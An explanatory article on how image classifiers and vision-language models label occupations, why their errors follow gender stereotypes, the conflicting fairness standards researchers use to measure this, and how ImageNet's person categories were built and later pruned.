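# Bias in how image classifiers label occupations and social roles

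## How an image classifier comes to name an occupation

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one or more labels from a list. Many of the pictures show people, and many of the labels name a job or social role, such as nurse, physician, chef, teacher or bridegroom. Photo libraries use these labels for search, and related programs describe pictures to blind users or help moderators screen online content. Researchers have repeatedly found that the labels are less reliable for some groups than for others, and that the mistakes tend to follow stereotypes. For example, a classifier is more likely to label a woman in hospital clothing a nurse and a man in the same clothing a physician.

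How an image classifier comes to name an occupation depends partly on the kind of classifier. Three kinds are in use, and they differ mainly in where the list of possible labels comes from.

### Fixed lists, matched captions and written answers

The oldest design is a neural network with a list of labels fixed before training. Its designers collect many example pictures for each label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the correct label usually gets the highest score. The network turns a picture into a vector, a long row of numbers that summarises the picture's shapes, textures and colours. Its last layer has a set of weights for each label, which it combines with the vector to calculate that label's score. The network can only output labels on its list. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that the usual 1,000-label version of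 ImageNet, the picture collection behind much of the field, has only three labels for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier with that list cannot label anyone a nurse, so it has to give a photograph of a nurse another label, perhaps "stethoscope".

A contrastive model does without the fixed list. It is one sort of vision-language model, meaning a model that handles pictures and text together. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced and which learned from 400 million pictures and the texts that went with them. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a vector, and the other half turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of a true pair together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a short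 text for each label, such as "A photo of a nurse." and "A photo of a physician.", and CLIP measures how nearly each text's vector points in the same direction as the picture's. That measure is the cosine similarity:

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector and $t_k$ is the vector of the text for label $k$. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

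$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the function favours the best match. For example, if the similarities were 0.27 for "nurse" and 0.25 for "physician", and $\tau$ were 0.01, the probabilities would be 88% and 12%. A small difference in similarity can therefore make the answer look confident. The probabilities also depend on which labels are on the list. If the person is a dental hygienist but the list contains only "nurse" and "physician", the probabilities of those two labels still add up to 100%.

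Choosing among labels in this way, without dedicated training examples for any of them, is called zero-shot classification. It lets a user ask about any occupation that has a name. It also means the vector for "nurse" reflects whatever the pictures paired with that word had in common, which may include the gender of the people in them.

A generative vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and runs these vectors through the same layers that process the words of the question. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers can use the finished answer or read the probabilities directly. In *VISOGENDER*, Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023) gave captioning models the start of a caption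 about a doctor and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word.

A model's written answer must still be converted into a label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of doing this. With an open question, the model answers in its own words and a second program finds the nearest label. A multiple-choice question offers a few labels, four in the paper's tests. A closed question supplies the entire list, but the model sometimes replies with a name that is not on it. The type of question matters a good deal. On ImageNet pictures whose labels the researchers had rechecked, LLaVA-OneVision (2024) scored 71% with the open question and 53% with the full list, when off-list replies counted as errors. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 78% with the open question and 81% with the full list. On the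 same pictures, the contrastive model SigLIP 2 (2025) scored 87%, and EVA-02 (2023), a classifier with a fixed list, scored 90%.

Those figures mostly concern objects, but the lesson also applies to occupations, because multiple-choice scores fell by 10 to 15% when Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong options with ones that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Picking "nurse" from a list that also includes physician, paramedic and dentist should be harder for the same model than picking it from a list with pilot, farmer and chef.

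### Why an occupation is unlike an object

An occupation is a fact about a person's employment, so it isn't directly visible in a picture the way a stethoscope is. Labour statisticians define an occupation by the tasks and duties of a job, and a person can belong to one through a main job, a second job or a past job. A photograph of a nurse on a beach may show no sign of the job, while an actor in scrubs may be mistaken for a nurse. Some labels have no visible signs at all. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask whether anyone could recognise a philanthropist from a picture.

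A picture offers cues to a person's work through clothing, tools, setting and activity. Sometimes these nearly settle the label, as when somebody is playing a guitar and the label is "guitarist", but often they do not. Annotators for *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 32,000 pictures for measuring fairness, could give a person two labels to handle cases such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse.

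The picture also shows the person's apparent gender, skin colour and age. These traits do not make someone a nurse, but they correlate with being one. For example, women hold about 87% of nursing jobs in the United States. A classifier that uses these traits will therefore be right more often, at least when the other cues are not enough to identify the occupation.

People also infer occupation from clothing and gender. Goldstein, Klosterman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of an Orthopaedic Surgeon's Attire on Patient Perceptions*, showed 238 patients photographs of a man and a woman in matching clothes and asked what each one's job was. Both were physicians in training. When they wore scrubs, 50.4% of the patients took the woman for a nurse and 20.9% for a surgeon, compared with 39.8% and 33.8% for the man. Adding a white coat raised the share who answered "surgeon" to 57.3% for the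 woman and 73.8% for the man. Because the study used only one model of each gender, some of the gap could come from the two individuals. But a separate survey, *Public Perceptions of Physician Attire and Professionalism in the US*, found a gap in the same direction, with 49.5% of respondents taking a man in scrubs for a surgeon and 40.7% taking a woman in scrubs for one.

The cues that do separate the jobs often vary from one workplace to another. Of the 148 patients in *Patient Perspectives Regarding Healthcare Professional Attire*, 75% told doctors from nurses by the colour of the uniform and 29% by the name tag. Only 3% mentioned the stethoscope. Uniform colour is much less useful to a classifier trained on pictures of many hospitals, each with its own colours, than to patients who know their hospital's colour code.

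### One hundred people in scrubs

In an invented example, photographs show 100 people in scrubs against a plain wall, with no badge, chart or ward visible. Sixty are nurses (52 women and 8 men) and 40 are physicians (16 women and 24 men). For simplicity, everyone in the example is visibly either a woman or a man, which is not true of all real people.

Sixty of the 100 are nurses, so a model that always outputs "nurse" is right 60 times. Of the 68 women, 52 are nurses, and of the 32 men, 24 are physicians, so a model that also uses gender can do better by labeling every woman a nurse and every man a physician. This rule is right 52 + 24 = 76 times, and no rule that uses only scrubs and gender can beat it. But it mislabels all 16 women physicians and all 8 men nurses, so every error falls on someone who departs from the stereotype. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still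 prefer it to the model that always outputs "nurse".

Researchers use a few standard quantities to bring such errors to light. Recall is the share of pictures truly in a category to which the model gives that category's label. For nurses as a whole it is 52 out of 60, or 87%, which looks respectable. Disparity is the difference in recall between two groups of people in the same occupation:

$$\text{disparity} = \text{recall}(\text{women nurses}) - \text{recall}(\text{men nurses}) = \frac{52}{52} - \frac{0}{8} = 100 \text{ percentage points}$$

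The gap among the physicians is just as wide, but favours the men. Gaps measured in real classifiers are smaller. Gustafson and colleagues tested a 2021 version of CLIP and found that recall for nurses was 12.9 percentage points higher when the person looked more stereotypically female, and recall for gardeners was 16.4 points higher when the person looked more stereotypically male. Their categories describe perceived gender presentation, which is how an annotator reads a person's gender from the picture and may differ from the person's identity. Such a gap does not prove that gender itself changed the label, because photographs of women and men in the same job may also differ in clothing, pose or setting.

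Bias amplification means that a model's predictions link a group and a label more strongly than its training data did. Suppose the training data had the same mix as the 100 people. Women make up 52 of the 60 real nurses, or 87%, but the gender rule labels 68 people "nurse", all of them women. Women's share of physicians falls from 40% in the data to zero in the predictions. The full metric combines such shifts over all groups and labels.

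Disparity and amplification can come apart, as a comparison of four rules shows:

| Rule | Right, out of 100 | Recall, women nurses | Recall, men nurses | Women among those labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "nurse" | 60 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| "Nurse" for women, "physician" for men | 76 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Random label, in the true proportions for each gender | about 64 | 76% | 25% | 87% |
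| Reads a badge that states the job | 100 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The random rule outputs "nurse" for 76% of women and 25% of men, which matches the share of each who are nurses. It therefore amplifies nothing, but its disparity is still 51 points. Always answering "nurse" produces no disparity but mislabels every physician. Only the badge, which adds better evidence to the picture, removes both amplification and disparity without reducing accuracy.

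An experiment in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) suggests why scrubs are such a hard case. The researchers inverted some ordinary pictures of objects to create two artificial groups, and varied how strongly group was correlated with object category. Models amplified the correlation mainly when they could recognise the group more easily than the category. The groups were not people, so applying the result to occupations is an inference, but it fits pictures of people in scrubs, where gender is often clear and the job is not.

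### From gender to job, and from job to gender

In the scrubs example, gender serves as evidence about the job. A model can also use the job as evidence about gender, for instance when a caption calls a surgeon behind a mask "he". "Gender bias" can mean either, and Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed how easily people confuse the two. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which introduced the measurement of bias amplification, had reported that a model tied keyboards to men more strongly than its training pictures did. Men appeared in 70% of the keyboard pictures, but in 83% of the cases where the model predicted a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the predictions and found that the model predicted keyboards less often than they occurred in pictures of men. In pictures with keyboards, it predicted men too often, 78% of the time. The error was in predicting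 gender, so improving keyboard recognition would not have fixed it.

Hiding the person makes the difference even clearer. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in the pictures, gender influenced their model's object predictions less, and objects influenced its gender predictions more. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) found the same in BLIP, an older captioning model, which relied more on surrounding objects to predict gender and race as the researchers covered more of the person.

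*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) showed generative models a picture of a face and told them to pick an occupation from a list. A face gives almost no evidence of a person's job, so any pattern in the answers has to come from appearance. In one pair of answers, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, cited a smile as a reason to choose "Engineer" for a man and "Homemaker" for a woman.

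In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested the reverse inference, from occupation to gender. They generated 60 pictures for each occupation, showing workers with no visible sign of gender, and gave them to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from 2024 and early 2025. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess "male" or "female", all four answered "male" for every chef. For nurses, between 42% and 67% of the answers were "female", depending on the model. Two of the four mostly answered "male" for preschool teachers, an occupation that is 97% women in the United States. The models leaned towards "male" across most jobs rather than simply following workforce figures, which would have led them to label nearly every nurse "female".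 This is a different fault from the one in the scrubs example.

Inferring gender from a job and inferring a job from gender also call for different repairs. A captioning program that always writes "person" cannot infer gender from a job, as Wang and Russakovsky observe, but it can still label every woman in scrubs a nurse. Some recent tests still combine both inferences in one question. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and other models whether a photograph contains a worker of a given gender and occupation. If a model answers "no" to a picture of a woman nurse, it may have missed the job or the gender, and a second question would be needed to find out which.

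## What a fair occupation label would be

Researchers who call an occupation label biased have different ideas of what a fair one would be. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers measure fairness in image tagging, which means attaching descriptive words to pictures. They found that each kind of measurement rests on a different belief about what should not happen, and that researchers rarely connect that belief to a concrete harm.

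### Four standards that conflict

Most research on occupation labels uses one or more of four fairness standards. The table applies them to the 100 people in scrubs: 52 female nurses, 8 male nurses, 16 female physicians and 24 male physicians.

| Standard | A rule that meets it | Result for the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender shares match the workforce | Random label, in the true proportions for each gender | About 36 wrong labels |
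| Gender shares are equal | "Nurse" for 30 women and 30 men | At least 44 wrong labels |
| Error rates are equal within each occupation | Always "nurse" | 40 wrong labels, one for every physician |
| No inference beyond what the picture shows | "Clinician in scrubs" for everyone | No wrong labels, but nobody's job identified |

Matching the workforce is easy to check, but a classifier can do it and still mislabel many individuals. The random rule labels about 52 women and 8 men "nurse", the correct totals, but about 18 of those 60 people are physicians. The standard also requires choosing a workforce (one hospital, one country or the world), and it treats today's gender shares as correct.

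Equal shares make more sense for a picture collection or a page of search results than for a classifier. A search page could show 8 female and 8 male nurses without mislabelling anyone. A classifier has to label all 100 people, and only 8 of the men are nurses. If it gives the label "nurse" to as many men as women, it makes at least 44 mistakes, even if it can identify everyone's job perfectly. A milder version requires the classifier to give the label to the same proportion of each gender. For example, it could label three quarters of each group as nurses, or 51 women and 24 men. It would then make at least 17 mistakes, including labelling 16 male physicians as nurses.

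Whether equal error rates are fair depends largely on which errors a researcher compares. The rule that labels every woman a nurse and every man a physician is wrong for 24% of the women and 25% of the men, which looks fair. But all the errors fall on women physicians and men nurses, which is why tests such as FACET compare recall between groups within an occupation. A classifier that always answers "nurse" is useless, but it passes that comparison. It also satisfies a related belief that Katzman and colleagues describe, that a person's face should not affect the occupation tag.

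Equal error rates for women and men also conflict with matching the workforce's gender shares. Suppose a model labels 80% of nurses and 80% of physicians correctly, whatever their gender. It will label about 45 women and 11 men "nurse", so women make up 80% of the people with that label, compared with 87% of the real nurses. With equal error rates, the two shares match only if the model never labels a physician "nurse". Otherwise, a developer who makes the shares match has to make the error rates unequal.

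The remaining standard is to describe only what the picture shows. "Clinician in scrubs" is right for all 100 people, but it would not help anyone looking for a nurse. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes how such caution affected Facebook's automatic picture descriptions for blind users. Facebook started with 200 common concepts and removed 103, including words for gender and others it considered disputed or hard to define visually. An artist later showed how the tool described famous photographs, including one of President Kennedy's motorcade in Dallas moments before the assassination, which it described as "Ten people, car."

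Developers often apply this standard with a confidence threshold. *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of tests for vision-language models, includes an instruction to judge occupation from uniforms, equipment and context, and to answer "Uncertain" when certainty is below 0.4. Facebook required about 80% confidence for ordinary concepts and as much as 98% for a few sensitive ones. In the scrubs example, a model whose confidence matched the true proportions would be 60% confident in "nurse" based on the scrubs alone, and 76% confident if it also used the fact that the person was a woman. A threshold of 0.4 would allow both guesses, while a threshold of 80% would block both. A threshold limits mistakes, but it doesn't stop the model from using gender. If nine in ten women in scrubs were nurses, the model would be 90% confident that a woman in scrubs was a nurse, and the 80% threshold would allow the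 guess.

A confidence threshold also works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Participants in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) guessed at personal attributes from everyday videos. They chose marketing or sales for 16% of their answers about occupation, although it was correct for only 2% of cases. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. Models may do better or worse, so developers would have to check this before relying on a threshold.

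Hanley and colleagues distinguish three uncertainties: whether a label is accurate, whether the category is stable and visible at all, and whether it is worth mentioning. For instance, a model may correctly recognise a wheelchair in a picture where the wheelchair is irrelevant.

### Harm to a group's standing

A wrong tag in a photo library rarely leads to someone losing a job or being refused a loan. Katzman and colleagues focus on representational harm, which occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a social group and, as a result, the group's standing in society. On this view, labelling one woman physician "nurse" is an error, but a pattern of such labels harms women, including those who never appear in a photograph.

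They distinguish four types. Stereotyping is the most familiar, and one of their examples is tagging women doctors as nurses. It can happen even when every tag is correct, for instance if a system tends to tag men by their profession and women by their looks. Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect, as when a system tags a religious group's wedding clothes "costume". Erasing means failing to recognise a group or things tied to its identity. The usual ImageNet list has a label for bridegrooms but none for brides, which is arguably a small case of erasure. Reifying means treating a social group as natural and fixed, with visible boundaries.

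A label may also deny people the chance to say who they are. "Bridegroom", for example, assigns a gender along with a role. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) counted this as a fifth type of representational harm. Katzman and colleagues treat it separately because it happens to an individual rather than a group, though they add that a pattern of such cases can produce all four other types.

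The types of harm do not correspond one-to-one with the four standards. A researcher could look for stereotyping by comparing shares, error rates or the words on the label list, and each might reveal something that the others don't. Fixing one harm can also cause another. A developer can avoid reifying gender by deleting the words for it, as Hanley and colleagues report that Google did in 2020, but deleting a group's name can erase the group. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends partly on the use. A social media company might delete a risky tag, while the makers of a tool for blind people might decide that leaving things out is worse than an occasional wrong word.

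Wang and colleagues tried to measure these harms in VinVL, a leading captioning system of 2021. To look for stereotyping, they counted captions containing a word the picture did not seem to support. The word might name something that was not there, be too specific, or refer to something that can't be seen. They put occupation adjectives in that last group, whatever the person was wearing. By this count, 65% of 17,360 captions had at least one unsupported word. The researchers call the figure an upper bound, and it is plainly a loose one, since their method could count "street" as too specific when an annotator had written "road". The figure is therefore better evidence of how hard the standard is to automate than of how often VinVL stereotyped anyone.

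The same researchers also found that VinVL was less likely to mention a tie in a picture if annotators had labelled the main person female, even after accounting for the size and position of the objects. A tie is visible, but it is also a cue to someone's role. A system that describes only visible things can therefore still treat women and men differently in which things it mentions.

### The case against reading roles from appearance

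Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, would go further than any of the four standards. Physiognomy is the old practice of judging people's inner qualities from their outward appearance, and they argue that computer vision has revived it. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Computer vision applied to people works like physiognomy, because it uses visible features to infer things that are not visible.
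2. Appearance gives no reliable knowledge of character or capability. Researchers who claim otherwise rely on poor stand-ins for what they want to measure and treat their own labels as facts about people.
3. No system classifies people neutrally. Even one meant only to describe them reflects its designers' decisions and affects how others judge them.
4. Judging people by appearance has long supported racist, sexist and class hierarchies, and automation extends its reach.
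5. More data cannot fix this, because the inference itself is unsound and unjust, and collecting the data would require more surveillance.

Stark and Hutson conclude that lawmakers should ban software that infers protected class status, character, capabilities or future social outcomes from physical or behavioural traits. Their definition of these systems does not mention a person's present job, so applying the argument to occupation labels extends it. The extension is small, because they list clothing among the traits that these systems analyse and note that people in the nineteenth century read character from dress as well as from faces.

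One can object that the category is too broad. They accept that it groups seemingly harmless technologies with harmful ones, but answer that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic ideas. They even count detecting a face as a crude physiognomic judgement. This makes the argument less helpful for occupations, because such a broad category cannot separate a program that recognises a pilot's uniform from one that guesses from someone's face whether they are a pilot.

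A more practical objection is that blind people want descriptions. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. All were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, groups that AI systems often misidentify. They wanted more detail about people's appearance than photo descriptions usually include, but 24 thought that concrete visual details, such as skin tone or clothing, were more appropriate than identity labels. They disagreed about whether AI should write such descriptions. Six wanted the feature released despite its biases, nine wanted developers to deal with the problems first, and ten doubted that it was appropriate at all.

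The interviews covered race, gender and disability, not jobs, and the researchers recruited people largely through activist groups. But clothing, which is often the best visible evidence of a job, was among the things participants most often described in their own photographs. *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (Stangl, Morris and Gurari, 2020), based on interviews with 28 blind or low-vision people, reports that what people want from an image description also depends on where they find the picture. In Microsoft's account of that research, one participant saw a use for knowing the race and gender of board members pictured on an employer's website.

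Stark and Hutson reject accessibility as a justification because phrenologists, who judged people by the shape of their skulls, also believed they were doing good. This is a fair warning to developers, but it does not address blind people's requests for descriptions. A better answer may lie in the museum guidelines that Hanley and colleagues studied. A consultant who advised on them would describe skin colour, which a viewer can see, but not ethnicity, which a viewer has to infer. The equivalent for a job would be "a person in blue scrubs with a stethoscope", which lets the listener infer the occupation as a sighted person would.

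This would not remove the stereotype. A listener who hears "a woman in scrubs" may well think "nurse", as half the patients did when the orthopaedic researchers showed them a woman physician in scrubs. But the listener's guess would not become part of the picture's label. Hanley and colleagues also warn that each detail carries extra weight in a short description, so "red nail polish" may substitute for a gender label.

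Descriptions alone work less well for photo search, because someone who types "nurse" expects to find pictures under that word. But a search index can list a picture under more than one job. If a photo library filed all 100 people in scrubs under both "nurse" and "physician", a search for "nurse" would find every nurse of either gender. It would also return 40 physicians, which is a nuisance, but the results would not imply that any particular woman is a nurse.

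### Uniforms and faces

The best reply to Stark and Hutson is that a uniform is better evidence of someone's job than a face is. People wear uniforms because of their jobs, often because an employer requires it, whereas taking a job doesn't change their facial features. The premise that appearance gives no reliable knowledge is therefore false for many uniforms, provided that the conclusion is about the wearer's job and not their character or ability. The premise is harder to reject for scrubs, which several occupations share, and for business suits, which are weak evidence of whether the wearer is a chief executive or a salesperson.

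The premise largely holds for faces. A program that guesses jobs from faces might beat chance by using gender, as the gender rule does in the scrubs example, but it would have learned who tends to hold a job rather than what the job looks like. Apparent success can also come from a badly designed test. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, by Bowyer, King and colleagues, argues that this explains the published claims to identify criminals from their faces. Anyone who claims to read jobs from faces would need to rule out the same mistake.

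The claim that more data cannot help also fits faces better than uniforms. More pictures of faces would only give a program a more exact estimate of the demographic pattern, while more data about uniforms could help it learn the colour code that a hospital's own patients rely on. But if people in two jobs wear identical scrubs and no badge is visible, no amount of training data will let the program tell the jobs apart.

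The premises about neutrality and hierarchy apply to uniforms as well as faces. Somebody has to decide whether the label list includes "nurse practitioner", and whether a tie is worth mentioning. Several jobs can also share a uniform, and a model that uses gender to choose among them reproduces the hierarchy. These premises support a ban on occupation labels when the model has only a face to go on, but for uniforms they support a narrower rule, which is to give the most specific label that the clothing and setting justify.

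A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the person in the picture. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and 24 said that people should control how AI describes them. If asked, a physician in scrubs could state their occupation, which the picture doesn't show.

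## The lists of labels and the people who check them

The makers of the best-known picture collections took a list of words, typed each word into image search engines, and had strangers check by eye whether the results matched. They did not ask the people in the pictures what they did for a living. A classifier trained on such a collection learns what a nurse or a chef looks like from the pictures that the search engines returned and the strangers accepted.

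### Fourteen jobs with recognisable clothes

The first programs for recognising occupations relied mainly on clothing. In *Predicting Occupation via Human Clothing and Contexts* (2011), Song, Wang and colleagues analysed small patches of the picture around a person's head, torso and shoulders, along with features of the background. Their method worked best with one person facing the camera.

In *What Do You Do?*, Shao, Li and Fu (2013) extended the idea to groups of people in any pose. They picked 14 of the more than 200 occupations listed in Wikipedia, mostly ones with distinctive hats or uniforms. The list included doctor, chef and teacher, but not nurse. They searched Google, Flickr and Facebook for the name of each occupation and related words, and collected over 7,000 pictures. Three specialists then removed unsuitable pictures and described the clothing in the rest. The occupation labels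 came from the search, so a picture of an actor in an apron could presumably be labelled "chef".

Their program first estimated how likely each person was to have visible attributes such as an apron, a helmet or a striped shirt. It then looked for the set of occupations that gave everyone in the photograph the highest total score:

$$J = \sum_i w_{y_i} \cdot z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{y_i,y_j} \cdot l_{ij}$$

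Here $z_i$ lists the attributes of person $i$, $y_i$ is the occupation the program is considering for that person, and $l_{ij}$ describes the relative position of persons $i$ and $j$. The weights $w$ come from training. The first sum is high when the occupations suit the clothes. The second is high when the occupations tend to appear together in that arrangement, as when a waiter stands beside a seated customer.

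Shao and colleagues measured average precision, which is 100% if the program ranks every true picture of an occupation above all the others:

| Occupation | Full program | Background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 75.1% | 31.5% |
| Lawyer | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Doctor | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Chef | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Teacher | 15.7% | 7.8% |

The scores are out of date, but their order still makes sense because soldiers wear uniforms and teachers do not. The program labelled teachers as other occupations more or less at random, even though the researchers had chosen occupations with recognisable clothes.

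In a later paper, *Predicting Occupation from Images by Combining Face and Body Context Information*, Chu and Chiu argued that a program could predict occupation from a single picture of a face, because faces carry information about age and gender, which are related to occupation. They were relying on the gender rule from the scrubs example, but treated it as a reason to think prediction could work.

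### Nouns, search engines and 50,000 workers

ImageNet, begun in 2009, had a much longer list. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, gives each group a short definition, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a greyhound is a kind of dog and a neurosurgeon is a kind of surgeon. WordNet's creators were describing a language, so they had no reason to leave out words for things that nobody can see.

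For each category, the ImageNet team downloaded pictures from several search engines, using synonyms and translations to add variety. As Yang and colleagues explain, search engines at that time matched words mostly to captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was correct. The team therefore hired more than 50,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check over 160 million candidates. A worker saw the name of a category, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing named. Pictures that enough workers agreed on went into the collection, which grew to 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of person.

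Asking workers whether a picture matches a label is reasonable for Burmese cats, but workers usually cannot tell a person's occupation from a picture. Yang and colleagues describe two reasons doubtful pictures were approved. People tend to say yes to such questions, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, which are the easiest to agree on. Pictures in the category "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Pictures of beekeepers mostly showed people with bees, although people are still beekeepers when they are away from their bees.

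As a safeguard, the ImageNet team required more agreement for categories that were harder to recognise, so these ended up with fewer pictures. But a category stayed in the collection if any pictures passed, and with so many candidate pictures, some usually did. "Chief executive officer", a job with no uniform or tools, ended up with 1,614 pictures, among the most of any person category.

### ImageNet Roulette

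For about two weeks in September 2019, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford let anyone upload a photograph and see how a classifier trained on these categories would label the people in it. *ImageNet Roulette*, the site's own account of the project, explains that its neural network learned only from the person categories, excluding proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures. The program looked for faces in each photograph and sent any it found to the network for labelling. If it found none, it sent the whole picture.

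One saved page of results has ten labels, including "judge advocate", "pharmacist", "neurosurgeon", "hatmaker" and "color-blind person". None of these is visible in a face. The page also shows each label's place in WordNet, whose categories reflect some old assumptions about who does which job. The group of words above "doctor" includes "medical man", and "barmaid" has its own category, defined as a female bartender.

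*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how *ImageNet Roulette* warned visitors to expect racist, misogynistic and cruel results, and how many visitors shared theirs on Twitter. These posts were good evidence of what the label list contained, because a classifier can only output labels on its list. They don't reliably show how often offensive labels appeared or whom they affected most, since people are more likely to share an insult than a dull answer. Paglen's studio built the network to make a point, and no company had been using it.

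*Excavating AI* (2019), the accompanying essay by Crawford and Paglen, describes the collection itself. A woman smiling in a bikini had a label made up of insults about her sexual behaviour, and a young man drinking beer had the label "alcoholic". The essay also points to labels such as "debtor" and "snob", which describe things a camera cannot record.

On 17 September 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. Yang and colleagues had started their review in September 2018, closed most downloads of the collection in January 2019, and submitted their paper in August, all before the website became popular. Crawford and Paglen often get the credit, and *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* attributes the removal to the project and the attention it drew. The publicity may have affected when the team announced the results,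 but it did not start the work. In a reply that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed, Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step and doubted that technical fixes to training data would solve the deeper problems.

Crawford and Paglen also drew criticism for showing JAFFE, a set of photographs of facial expressions, in two exhibitions. Michael Lyons, who helped create JAFFE, accused them in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) of objecting to the use of people's faces without permission and then doing it themselves. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he added that the exhibitions broke JAFFE's terms of use, which allow only non-commercial scientific research. He also disputed their essay's account of JAFFE claim by claim. By then, the essay had appeared again, nearly unchanged, in an art publication and a scholarly journal.

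The objection about consent is strong, and it applies to ImageNet's makers too. The factual errors that Lyons alleges concern a collection with no occupation labels. They are a reason to check the essay's other claims, but not a defense of ImageNet's person categories, more than half of which its own team decided to remove.

### From 2,832 categories to 158

Yang and colleagues narrowed the list in two main steps:

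| Stage | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing offensive and sensitive labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing labels that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

For the first step, 12 graduate students from four countries sorted the categories into offensive, sensitive and safe. Offensive labels included slurs and profanity. Sensitive labels could hurt someone if a program applied them wrongly, and included religions, ethnic groups and words such as "thief" and "underling". The students had instructions to reject a category if they could think of any reason against it, and they rejected 1,593. These included at least one job, "taxi dancer", which means someone paid to dance with customers.

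The remaining 1,239 categories were called "safe", meaning only that the words themselves were not offensive. Yang and colleagues stress that inferring a safe label from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. "Epidemiologist" and "demographer", for instance, were both classed as safe. FACET later drew on these categories for its own list.

The second step was meant to remove labels like these. It used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Crowd workers read each category's name and definition and rated it from 1, "very hard" to picture, to 5, "very easy". The researchers collected at least four ratings per category and stopped when the latest three were all within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. They then averaged all the ratings for that category. Each category received 8.8 ratings on average.

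The median score was 2.60, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more. Rock star (4.86), beekeeper (4.6) and cashier (4.20) met that threshold, but epidemiologist, piano maker and mover did not. Yang and colleagues recommended against training classifiers on the 1,081 categories that scored below 4, and said the threshold could be adjusted.

### Easy to picture, hard to recognise

Imageability scores reflect how easily a worker can picture something from a word, but a classifier has to find the word from a picture. A label can be easy to picture and still be hard to assign correctly, and a high score may just mean that a stereotype comes to mind quickly. Most people can easily imagine a nurse in scrubs, for instance, but in the scrubs example 40 of the 100 people dressed that way are physicians.

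"Nurse" is an awkward case for another reason, because the researchers had decided its score in advance. To catch careless workers, they mixed in 20 categories with supposedly obvious answers. Ten, including nurse, skier and fighter pilot, had a correct answer of 5, and ten, including agnostic and delegate, had a correct answer of 1. They calculated each worker's error as

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{rating}_i - \text{correct answer}_i)^2}$$

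where $n$ is the number of these questions that the worker answered. They discarded all ratings from anyone with an error of 2.0 or more. A worker who answered all 20 and went wrong only by giving "nurse" a 1 would have an error of about 0.9 and remain in the study. With only four questions answered, the same rating would produce an error of exactly 2.0, and the worker would be out. So would a cautious worker who gave every question a 3. Yang and colleagues present nurse as a category on which the workers clearly agreed. Some of that agreement may be real, but the quality check tended to remove people who disagreed.

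The instructions gave "professor" as an example of a word in the middle of the scale, explaining that different professors can look very different, and suggested a score between 2 and 4 for such words. Yet *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) lists professor among the 158 categories that survived, so it scored at least 4. The workers apparently found professors easier to picture than the researchers had expected, though that doesn't make actual professors any easier to recognise by sight.

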